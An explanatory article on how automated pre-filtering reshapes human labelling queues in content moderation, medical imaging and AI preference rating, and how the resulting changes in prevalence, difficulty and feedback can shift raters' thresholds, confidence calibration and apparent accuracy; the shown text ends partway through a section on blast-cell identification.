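# Deskilling and Calibration Drift Among Annotators Who See Only What Automation Rejects

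## How labelling work is divided between machines and people

Data labelling means assigning cases to categories. A label may record whether a post breaks a platform's rules, whether a mammogram shows a possible cancer, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Organisations use labels to act on individual cases, or to train and test software. Raters are the people who assign the labels, including annotators, content moderators and radiologists reading screening images.

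Raters once labelled every case themselves, but many organisations now run an automated filter first. The filter, usually a machine-learning model, gives each case a label and a score for how likely that label is to be right. If the score clears a threshold the organisation has chosen, the organisation keeps the machine's label and nobody looks at the case. Human raters label the rest.

Automation can save a great deal of labour, but a rater who used to see obvious cases along with difficult ones now sees mainly those the machine could not label. Researchers have studied the machine's accuracy far more than whether months of this work alter the rater's judgement.

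### One post's route through the system

Suppose a Facebook user posts a picture of a false headline about public health. A model predicts whether the post breaks a rule. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), separate software then uses that prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a review team. If the picture closely matches one that Meta has already removed, the software can handle it and millions of copies without human review.

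Suppose a second user changes two words, which makes the headline true but leaves the picture looking almost the same. A person who reads it will easily notice the difference, but software struggles to detect it. The software's score determines what happens next. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), its systems may remove a post when they are "near-certain" of a violation, and they put it forward for review when they are less certain.

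Meta ranks posts awaiting review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, rather than by date. A doctored headline that thousands of people are sharing therefore goes near the top. A reviewer makes the final decision, and Meta uses it to train the model. After enough of these decisions, the model can handle similar posts itself, and they stop reaching reviewers. Meta considers this an improvement because its reviewers used to spend much of their time on user reports about posts that plainly broke no rule, and now concentrate on severe, viral and ambiguous material.

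The machine's share of the work is growing quickly. In June 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that AI handled half of Meta's content review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. IT-Online reported that automation accounted for about 178 million of the 184 million videos TikTok removed worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. That is 97% of removals, not 97% of reviews, because neither number includes videos that a moderator watched and left up.

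People still make what Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) calls "the most complex, high‑impact decisions", including final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the shift to AI enforcement had been a "mess" and that some teams had shrunk to half their former size. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans. Because that figure is relative to human reviewers, it would make the systems look better than they are if the reviewers' accuracy had fallen since their queue changed. Nothing published with the figure shows whether it has.

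### Medical images and AI outputs

In medicine, breast-screening trials have used a software score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The labelling of medical text, which supplies training data for clinical software, follows the moderation pattern more closely. In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained four language models to mark up chest X-ray reports, one each for anatomy, findings that are present, findings that are absent, and findings that the radiologist left uncertain, such as "possible edema". Each type has its own confidence threshold. The software accepts a report without human review only if at least 90% of the items it found clear their thresholds, or 95% in a stricter setting. Between 55 and 90% of reports passed, scoring 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1 for agreement with expert labels, and the rest would go to experts. This could save a lot of manual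 work, since a report takes one to three minutes to mark up by hand and a useful collection holds 50,000 of them.

The third setting is the rating of AI outputs. Developers train chatbots partly on preference labels, which raters produce by picking the better of two answers. A reward model then learns to predict those choices and supplies the training signal. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind call combining human and AI ratings case by case "hybridization".

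*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that leaves very little labelling to people. A large language model (LLM) labels every pair of answers, and a reward model is trained on the results. The system then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support their labels. It keeps the labels at the top of the ranking and, without human review, reverses those at the very bottom, where the scores clearly contradict them. People label pairs from just above that bottom group, where the scores neither clearly support nor clearly contradict the label, and the cycle repeats. On two standard datasets, this matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. Raters do not see the easy pairs, apart from a spot check on fewer than 0.1% of the pairs.

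People can also work at the start of the process. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), people verified a small "gold" set under a strict protocol, and LLMs then used the gold examples as guides to label at scale, producing 26 million curated pairs. These raters set the standard instead of handling leftover items, so any shift in their standard would pass into a great many machine labels.

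Developers divide the work in much the same way when they evaluate a finished model. An LLM "judge" grades the outputs, and *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) starts from the premise that experts should label only those the judge is least sure about. Even these cases may go to a machine instead. The judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) passes its uncertain cases to a stronger LLM. This judge costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements, against $12 for GPT-6.

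### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Two lines of research stand behind these systems. In selective prediction, a model may decline to answer. It gives its label when its confidence is at or above a threshold and abstains otherwise, and the theory has little to say about what happens to the case afterwards. Learning to defer brings the person into the calculation. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard form, in which a system has a classifier that labels cases and a rejector that chooses who decides. Write *x* for the case, *y* for its true label and *m* for the label the person would give. The best rejector hands the case over when

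P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max<sub>*k*</sub> P(*y* = *k* | *x*).

A case goes to a person when their chance of getting it right is higher than the probability of the most likely label, which is the machine's best chance of being right. If a moderator is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of post and the most likely label has a probability of 70%, the post goes to the moderator. If the probability is 95%, the machine labels it.

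The left-hand side is the weak point because it has no date and no record of what the person has been looking at lately. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) write in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that most methods treat experts as "static oracles with constant performance". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) add in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study, that early work often ignored how the delegating system itself affects people's performance.

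Some designs go further and assume that reviewers never err. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold for content moderation by minimising cost, and set the price of a human review at about 0.64 of the price of an undetected mistake. Their formula counts the whole cost of a mistake as saved whenever the filter sends a wrong machine label to a person. If reviewers caught only 64% of the machine's mistakes, sending those mistakes to them would save nothing, even before counting any correct labels that they wrongly overturned.

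Human accuracy changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy cases fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In a public set of image labels, they also found nine annotators who passed every attention check but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. This is a small group, but attention checks are a common safeguard and did not detect the decline.

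Several groups have begun to model experts whose accuracy changes over time. Zhang and colleagues make accuracy depend on how many cases a person has handled in the session. One of their simulated experts starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%, resetting after each session. Mou and colleagues give the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to the rejector, the component that decides which cases go to the expert. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), simulated experts can drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing.

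This is progress, though mostly on tiredness. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a hundred easy cases tire a person exactly as much as a hundred hard ones, and a night's rest brings full recovery. The model doesn't include slow changes caused by the kind of case in the queue. Mou and colleagues' system might detect such a change, since it tracks results rather than time. However, it can learn only from cases it has already sent to the person, and only if somebody later checks the answers. Their experts, too, are simulated.

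### Measuring a rater

Anyone who says a rater has changed needs to specify in what respect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break the rules, so the prevalence, or share of cases that are truly positive, is 10%. The table gives invented counts for one rater at the start and after each of two changes.

| | Rule-breaking posts flagged (of 100) | Acceptable posts flagged (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
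|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 90 | 80% | 90% | 2.1 |
| After becoming stricter about evidence | 68 | 45 | 68% | 95% | 2.1 |
| After becoming worse at the task | 70 | 149 | 70% | 83% | 1.5 |

Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the rater flags. Specificity is the share of true negatives that the rater leaves alone. Both depend on two underlying things, which signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the rater switches from "no" to "yes". Discriminability, written d′, is how well the rater can tell positives from negatives wherever the criterion lies. The usual formula is

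d′ = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For the rater at the start, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, which gives 2.12. The formula assumes that the evidence for positives and for negatives follows two normal curves of equal width, and real raters fit that only roughly.

Sensitivity falls by about the same amount in both later rows, so a manager who tracked only missed violations could not tell the two problems apart. The stricter rater can still tell good posts from bad as well as before but now requires more evidence before flagging a post, which clearer instructions might correct. The rater in the last row has lost some of the ability to tell them apart. Tracking overall accuracy would be no better, because the stricter rater judges 923 posts correctly, up from 890, while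 missing 12 more violations.

The table does not cover confidence calibration, which is the match between how sure a rater or model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated rater who claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred labels gets about ninety of them right.

People who complain that a rater has "lost calibration" may therefore mean either of two faults. Often they mean that the rater's criterion has moved, so that the rater now passes posts that colleagues would flag. Moderation teams that hold calibration sessions are usually trying to bring everyone back to the same criterion. But the phrase can also mean that the rater's confidence no longer matches their accuracy. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this sense where it raises the idea of giving less weight to "less calibrated individuals" when pooling ratings. Either fault can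 occur without the other. The rater in the top row could go from 89% sure to 99% sure on average without changing a single label, and the stricter rater could know exactly how often the new labels are right.

Confidence calibration matters even more for the filter, because confidence determines whether a machine or a person labels the case. Lail tested an LLM judge on 500 weighted three-sided dice, asking it to predict the results of 100 rolls from a written description and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The judge's average confidence was 90.9 when it had no information about a die, but only 14.8 when it had a strong description and its predictions were almost exactly right. A filter that relied on these scores would accept the judge's guesses and send its most accurate answers to people.

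### What could change in the rater

A filter could influence raters in several ways, each with a different effect on these measures. It changes the prevalence in the queue, and raters may move their criterion in response. It also removes the clear cases, which may have served as reference points. Without them, a rater's standards may drift, so that the same kind of post gets a different label in June than in January under the same written rules. Where the filter also shows its own suggestion, raters may come to follow it against the other evidence (automation bias) or check it less carefully because it is usually right (complacency). Raters who no longer do the whole task may also lose the ability to do it unaided (deskilling), which would lower their d′ on ordinary cases.

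The four questions are whether thresholds move, whether standards drift, whether raters defer to the machine, and whether their skills fade. Few studies have followed raters on a filtered queue for long enough to answer any of these directly. Most of the evidence comes from similar situations, such as laboratory search tasks, radiologists working alongside software, and crowdworkers labelling for an hour or two. This evidence applies better to some of the questions than to others.

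## What the filter leaves in the human queue

A rater's results can change on the day an organisation switches on a filter, before anything about the rater has changed. The filter alters the proportion of positive cases in the human queue, how hard the cases are, how often people disagree about them, and how often anyone learns the right answer. A manager who overlooks these effects may blame the rater for the different results.

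### Three kinds of filter

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts and 500 of them break its rules, a prevalence of 5%. The filter may clear posts that are plainly acceptable, remove posts that plainly break the rules, or do both, and which posts reach the raters depends on which of these it does.

| Filter | Posts it settles | Posts left for raters | Violations among them | Prevalence in the queue |
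|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Clears obviously acceptable posts | 8,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| Removes obvious violations | 400 | 9,600 | 100 | about 1% |
| Does both | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

In this example, the filter that clears acceptable posts mistakenly clears 100 violations among its 8,000 posts, and no rater will ever see them. The other 400 violations are in the queue, so one in five posts that raters see is a violation, up from one in twenty before filtering. If the filter instead removes only obvious violations, raters have to search 9,600 posts for the remaining 100 violations.

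The filter that does both removes 400 violations and clears 7,600 acceptable posts. Prevalence stays at 5%, so a manager who watched only that number would think the work had not changed, even though the queue no longer contains the posts that were easy for the software to classify. Prevalence in the queue rises if violations are rarer among the settled posts than in the whole stream, and falls if they are more common. The amount of work a filter saves is therefore a poor guide to its effect on prevalence. Two of these filters settle 8,000 posts each, but one leaves four times as many violations in the queue as the other.

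The change can be much larger than in this example. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied accounting software that assigns each transaction to a category, which a bookkeeper then confirms or corrects. Over six months, 483 bookkeepers checked 541,621 transactions and corrected 29% of them. The researchers trained a second model to predict which categories a bookkeeper would confirm, and tested it on past transactions from businesses it had not seen. If bookkeepers had received only the 20% of transactions that the model rated least likely to be confirmed, 92.5% of their queue would have needed correcting. Because the test used old records, it cannot show whether bookkeepers used to agreeing with the software most of the time would have adjusted.

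### The same rater, a lower score

Suppose a rater labels 10,000 posts and is right about 98% of the 8,000 that a filter could handle and 75% of the other 2,000. The rater gets 7,840 and 1,500 right, or 93.4% overall. Once the filter handles the 8,000, the rater sees only the other 2,000. The rater's accuracy falls by more than 18 points, to 75%, with no loss of skill and the same 500 mistakes on those posts as before.

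The rater's accuracy may keep falling as the filter improves. Suppose the rater correctly labels 85% of the items in one half of the queue and 65% in the other, for an average of 75%. If a new version of the filter handles the easier half, the rater's accuracy drops to 65%. On a chart covering a year, this would look very much like deskilling, even though the rater's skill hasn't changed.

The case mix also distorts comparisons between people and machines. A rater who scores 75% on the queue might score 98% on the posts the filter settles, and would then be more accurate than a filter that scores 97% on those posts. Measuring discriminability instead does not remove the distortion, because d′ also falls when the positives and negatives in the queue look more alike. A fair comparison over time has to correct for the case mix.

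A real rater's score falls further if the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people, as they often are. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, human accuracy was 80.6% on all cases and 71.3% on the ones the system deferred. But some cases that are hard for software, such as the headline with two changed words, are easy for people.

With images, the difficulty can lie in the picture itself. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to review boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. The model also estimated its uncertainty about each box's position. Earlier research had linked this kind of uncertainty to poor image quality and partly hidden objects, problems that more training data cannot fix. People who saw no uncertainty scores were less likely to adjust a box when the model was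 less sure of it. They often moved boxes that were already well placed and left alone the most uncertain ones, which needed the most correction. They were reviewing whole images rather than a filtered queue, but the result suggests that people do not always notice which cases are hard.

### Cases on which people disagree

A case can also be hard because reasonable people judge it differently. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) analysed 106,618 Instagram comments, each rated by five crowdworkers as not bullying or as mild, moderate or severe bullying. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

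Alpha was 0.32 over all the comments. The researchers then kept only the 9,553 comments that at least three of the five workers had called bullying and that had a single most common severity level. On the same four-point scale, alpha fell to 0.09. Leaving out the "not bullying" votes gave 0.19. The labels hadn't changed, but the researchers had set aside many comments that most workers considered harmless, and agreement about those had raised the overall figure. If a filter cleared the same comments, a manager who tracked agreement might conclude that the team had suddenly lost its shared standard. A real filter would sort the comments less neatly than the workers' own votes did, so the fall might be smaller.

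Workers usually disagreed about the severity of the remaining comments. All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of them, and for about three-quarters, no level received four votes.

Bisharat and colleagues found that model confidence barely identified the comments people dispute. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's uncertainty scored 0.54 as a detector of disputed comments. The model also made 1.9 times as many errors on disputed comments as on clear ones, though part of that gap arises because the "correct" label is itself shaky when votes are split. A filter that relies on model confidence would therefore settle many disputed comments by itself and send people some that they all find clear. This result covers only comments that most workers already considered bullying. A filter that first cleared the harmless ones would still leave people with a more contentious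 queue than before.

Deliberately setting aside the disputed comments made little difference to the model's accuracy. When the researchers set aside the 30% of comments about which the model was least confident, it was right about 77.0% of the rest. Also using perfect knowledge of how much the workers had disagreed to choose which comments to set aside raised this to only 77.2%. With half the comments set aside, the same knowledge seemed to help more, raising accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. The researchers discounted part of that gain because removing the most disputed comments leaves an easier test. A harder mix of comments can likewise make a rater look worse.

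### Confidence on hard and easy cases

A harder queue can also disrupt confidence calibration, because people do not lower their confidence enough when the work gets harder. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the effect in 1977. In that study they counted a question as easy if many participants had answered it correctly, which exaggerates the effect. Their 1980 paper, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided this by fixing the difficulty in advance. They wrote 500 questions with two possible answers, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, and assumed a question would be harder when the two numbers being compared were closer. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to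 100%, that it was right.

The 35 participants answered 81.4% of the easy questions correctly and 57.8% of the hard ones. Of the 12 people with no training in judging probabilities, ten were underconfident on the easy half, but the group was clearly overconfident on the hard half. Between the two halves, their average confidence changed only 37% as much as their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that people without this training would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right, close to the roughly 80% from their 1977 study.

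If confidence falls 37% as far as accuracy, the rater whose accuracy fell from 93.4% to 75% would lose roughly 7 points of confidence. If that rater had been 90% sure on average, and so slightly underconfident, they would become 83% sure and 8 points overconfident. The 37% ratio comes from quiz questions and varied widely between people, so the true figure for a moderator could be quite different.

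Fifteen other participants had received feedback on their calibration in an earlier study. They were the best calibrated group overall, but their confidence followed difficulty no better than untrained people's did. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that this group had been lucky, because the new test was about as hard as the one they had trained on. By the same reasoning, a rater who learned to judge confidence on the full stream could be overconfident on the queue. Even eight people who knew the research on overconfidence adjusted only 60% as much as they should have.

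### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Part of the hard-easy effect comes from how researchers calculate overconfidence, which they define as average confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. For example, two people might each be 75% sure on average and get 75% right in the long run. If one gets 80% right by luck, the test looks easy and that person looks underconfident by 5 points. If the other gets 70% right by bad luck, the test looks hard and that person looks overconfident by 5 points, even though both people's confidence matched their long-run accuracy.

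The limits of the confidence scale add to the problem. A reporting error can only lower the stated confidence of someone who is certain (100%) and only raise that of someone who is guessing (50%), so careless reporting makes people look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, corrected for both problems in 17 sets of results from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 2 points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

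Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gave a mathematical proof of the wider point. Write *d* for the proportion correct on a test and *f* for average confidence. Across a series of tests,

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*).

A hard-easy effect is a negative relationship between accuracy and overconfidence. The relationship is always negative if confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Even someone whose confidence is exactly right on every question will nearly always meet that condition, because luck makes their results vary more than their confidence. Merkle concluded that researchers cannot infer from finding the effect anything about how people form their confidence.

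The proof establishes the direction of the effect but not its size, and luck matters less as the number of cases grows. In the 1980 experiment, each person answered 250 questions of each kind, which the researchers had sorted beforehand, so luck can explain only a little of the result. The ends of the scale may explain more. Even if raters' stated confidence is too high only because they report it carelessly, a manager who uses it still has a problem.

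A better reason to expect overconfidence in a human queue is that a filter selects the cases. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed that people learn from everyday experience how reliable a clue is and base their confidence on that. For example, when one large West German city had a team in the top football league and another did not, the city with the team was the larger 91% of the time. Someone who relies on this clue will be well calibrated on pairs of cities drawn at random, but overconfident on a quiz whose author picked pairs where the clue often fails.

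A filter could make a moderator overconfident. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a certain threatening phrase and 900 of them break the rules. A moderator who has learned this will be about 90% sure that any post with the phrase is a violation. The filter then removes 800 plain threats, all of them violations. Of the 200 posts still in the queue, many are jokes, song lyrics or news reports, and only 100 break the rules. A moderator who is still 90% sure that each one is a violation will be right half the time.

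The review by Juslin and colleagues supports this account. They compared 95 sets of results from hand-picked questions with 35 from questions drawn at random. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked questions and 72% on the random ones. Part of the difference in overconfidence remained when they compared hard sets with the same accuracy, where people were 10 points overconfident on the hand-picked questions and 5 points on the random ones. The sets came from many separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. A filter also chooses cases differently from a quiz author, and it would mislead raters most where they rely on the same clues as the machine.

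### Fewer answers to learn from

The moderator could learn that the phrase has become a poor guide only by finding out which decisions were wrong. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, used probability theory to examine when an ideally consistent person should expect to be well calibrated. Such a person should always expect to be well calibrated if they learn the outcome of every earlier case before judging the next one. Without those outcomes, they should expect it only under further conditions.

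Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check the rain gauge the next day. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, found that forecasters were quite well calibrated, while most other people were not. The review suggested that years of daily practice might be the reason, but had little evidence on how much training good calibration takes.

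There is no objective test for whether an insult is "moderate" or "severe", so labels are usually checked against other raters' opinions. This works well for clear cases and badly for disputed ones. In the Instagram study, 28.6% of the bullying comments had three votes for one severity level and two for another, so one person changing their mind could have reversed the result. In another 20.4%, no level had more than two votes. When Bisharat and colleagues scored each worker against the majority of the other four, the average was 0.53 out of 1. Telling one of these workers that a label was wrong would often mean only that the others had outvoted them. A filter that clears the obvious cases removes those for which a manager could most easily have given an undisputed answer.

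The bookkeepers got even less feedback. The only sign that a correction was wrong was a different reviewer overturning it, so a correction that stood could have been right or could have been an error nobody noticed. Between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections stood, whether the bookkeeper was in the first week with a client or past the sixteenth. Sinha and Pandey took this to mean that good judgement is a stable trait, and noted that time on the job had not given reviewers feedback on outcomes. However, learning would be hard to detect with a measure so close to 100%. The measure also leaves out every case in which a bookkeeper wrongly confirmed the software's answer.

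The corrections then became training data for the software. If a bookkeeper kept making the same mistake, the software could learn it and later suggest the same wrong category, which the bookkeeper might take as confirmation.

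## How the share of positive cases moves a rater's threshold

A filter that changes the share of positive cases in the human queue may also change how a rater judges a doubtful case. A moderator who used to find one violation in twenty posts, and now finds one in five, has some reason to flag more readily. Signal detection theory gives the criterion that minimizes errors at each prevalence. Raters follow it only some of the time, and in some experiments they have shifted their criterion in the opposite direction.

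### The best threshold

Suppose each post gives the rater some amount of evidence, *x*, that it breaks the rules. The formula for d′ assumes that *x* is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for acceptable posts and violations. We can scale *x* so that this standard deviation is 1 and the mean is 0 for acceptable posts and d′ for violations.

Write *p* for the prevalence. If a missed violation costs as much as a false alarm (an acceptable post that the rater flags), the rater should flag a post whenever it is more likely than not to be a violation. At evidence *x*, the height of the violation curve divided by the height of the acceptable curve is e<sup>d′*x* − d′²/2</sup>. A violation is the likelier explanation when this ratio is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is the odds against a violation before anyone has looked at the post. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* gives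 the best criterion:

*x* = d′/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/d′.

The first term is the midpoint between the two curves, which is where the criterion should be at 50% prevalence. The second term raises the criterion when violations are rare and lowers it when they are common. The results for a rater with a d′ of 2 are as follows.

| Prevalence | Best criterion | Violations flagged | Acceptable posts flagged |
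|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |

When a filter raises the prevalence of violations from 5% to 20%, a rater who adjusts their threshold perfectly flags almost twice the share of violations and more than six times the share of acceptable posts, while their d′ stays the same. In a filtered queue of 1,000 posts, this adjustment reduces mistakes from about 142 to 112.

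Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm. Multiplying (1 − *p*)/*p* by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss accounts for this. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the best criterion at 5% prevalence is 1.00, the same as at 50% with equal harms. But a rise in prevalence from 5% to 20% lowers the best criterion by 0.78, whatever the ratio of harms.

A filter also removes easy posts, which lowers d′ and can counteract the effect of higher prevalence. If d′ fell from 2 to 1 as prevalence rose to 20%, the best criterion would be 1.89 and the rater would flag only 19% of violations, down from 32% before the filter. The new prevalence alone is therefore not enough to predict the share of violations a rater will flag.

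### When the label should stay put

A borderline post with evidence of 2.0, seen by a rater whose d′ is 2, has a 28% chance of breaking the rules at 5% prevalence and a 65% chance at 20%. The rater's best guess is therefore to pass the post at 5% prevalence and flag it at 20%.

This reasoning assumes that the rater is guessing at a fact they cannot see. For example, a shadow on a mammogram is either cancer or not, and a biopsy can settle which. But a moderator deciding whether an insult counts as "severe" often has all the relevant information and only has to decide where the rule draws the line. That doesn't depend on how many severe insults are elsewhere in the queue. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. A shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run short, but a radiologist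 should not widen the concept of a tumour because tumours have become scarce.

Even a sensible shift in threshold can make labels misleading to compare or reuse. Suppose the filter goes live in June, and in July raters label as "violations" the kind of borderline posts they labeled "acceptable" in May. A chart of monthly violations then shows a rise that did not happen, and a model trained on both months learns from contradictory examples. An auditor who labels a random sample of the whole stream, where 5% of posts are violations, would also pass posts that the queue's raters flag, even though neither had made a bad guess.

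### Rare targets go unnoticed

People tend to miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for guns and knives in simulated airport X-rays. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed a considerably larger share of the weapons. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) notes that the main cause was a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon.

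Many later experiments have found the same thing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of about 50% and one of 30% or less. The criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, while d′ showed no reliable change. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean some weak results were never published, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The size of the average is therefore uncertain, though it would take a great many missing results to reverse its direction.

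Raters' thresholds shifted more when the gap in prevalence was wider. The gaps in these studies ranged from 25 to 48 percentage points, so a filter that raises prevalence from 5% to 20% would probably have a smaller effect than most of them found.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe compared how radiologists read the same cancers in ordinary clinical work and in a list with many more cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of them in the clinic and 12% in the enriched list, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study.

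Some kinds of target can also be much rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Two human queues with 5% violations could therefore produce different misses if the violations in one are mostly spam and those in the other are small numbers of many different offences.

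Fewer studies have tested what happens when positives are common, as they are after a filter clears obvious negatives. The results so far show the opposite shift from the one seen with rare targets. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, both forensic trainees and novices became more willing to call two prints a match when most pairs did match.

Most of these tasks involve search, and people searching for something rare also tend to stop looking too soon. A radiologist scanning a mammogram or a moderator watching a long video could make that mistake. But a moderator who has read a one-line comment has nothing left to search, so the findings may apply less well to that task.

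### Rare targets can also widen the concept

In 2018, Levari and colleagues reported the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50% for some students and fell to 6% after the first 200 dots for the others. The students who saw fewer blue dots began to call dots "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue", while the other students' answers barely changed.

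Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change and tried several ways to eliminate it. They warned people that blue dots would "definitely decrease", told them to be consistent, paid them for consistency, and made the decrease sudden instead of gradual. The effect persisted each time. It also appeared when people judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. People who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals came to see ambiguous ones as unacceptable.

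One of the experiments made blue dots more common instead of rarer, and people became less likely to call a given dot blue. This direction of change matters more for many filtered queues. If moderators behaved the same way, a filter that cleared harmless posts and left a queue full of insults would make them more tolerant of a mild insult, whereas a rater minimising errors would become less tolerant.

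The formula cannot explain concept change, and neither can other models that minimise errors. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a small neural network on a similar task in which one category became rare. On a test where that category was rare, the network recognised only 61% of the rare items but nearly all the common ones, so it was biased towards the common category. People may instead judge each item by its rank among those they have seen recently. A bluish-purple dot looks quite blue after a long run of purple ones.

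### Feedback changes the direction

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, set out to explain why the two lines of research disagreed. They noticed that the classic search experiments usually told people after each answer whether it was right, while the dot experiments did not.

A rater who flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives says "yes" to 45 of 100 cases at 50% prevalence, with 10 misses and 5 false alarms. At 10% prevalence, the same rater says "yes" to only 17 of 100 cases, with 2 misses and 9 false alarms. A rater who gets feedback sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and may become stricter. A rater without feedback sees only that they are saying "yes" less often, may suspect they have become too strict, and may start saying "yes" more often.

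Lyu and colleagues recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 blue-to-purple dots with feedback and another 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, and then the share dropped to 10% with no announcement. With feedback, people called fewer dots blue after the drop at every point on the colour range, but without feedback they called more dots blue. Their d′ stayed about the same, so only the criterion had moved.

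A second experiment with 48 people replaced the dots with shapes that ran from bumpy to rounded. Feedback again made people stricter when the rounded shapes became rare. Without feedback, people widened the category unless they had already done the condition with feedback. Those people kept the strict criterion they had just learned, and their later answers showed no concept change. The effect did not reverse in separate checks on the colours, the texture of the stimuli and the way people responded.

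When targets were rare, feedback also led people to sometimes reject even the bluest dots and the roundest shapes, which no reasonable criterion would exclude. Their answers became slightly faster, by 31 milliseconds for dots and 57 for shapes, so haste may explain some of these errors.

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues partly supports this. Feedback after each trial increased the low-prevalence effect by about one standard deviation, but the overall pattern suggests that in search tasks the effect exists without feedback too. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but only one publication had tested them, so it is too early to conclude that a moderator's monthly accuracy report has no influence.

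### From coloured dots to blood cells

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) repeated the comparison on a task closer to professional work, using photographs of white blood cells instead of coloured dots. A blast cell is an abnormal cell that often signals leukaemia. The researchers analysed results from 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, and told none of them how common blast cells would be. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% partway through each condition.

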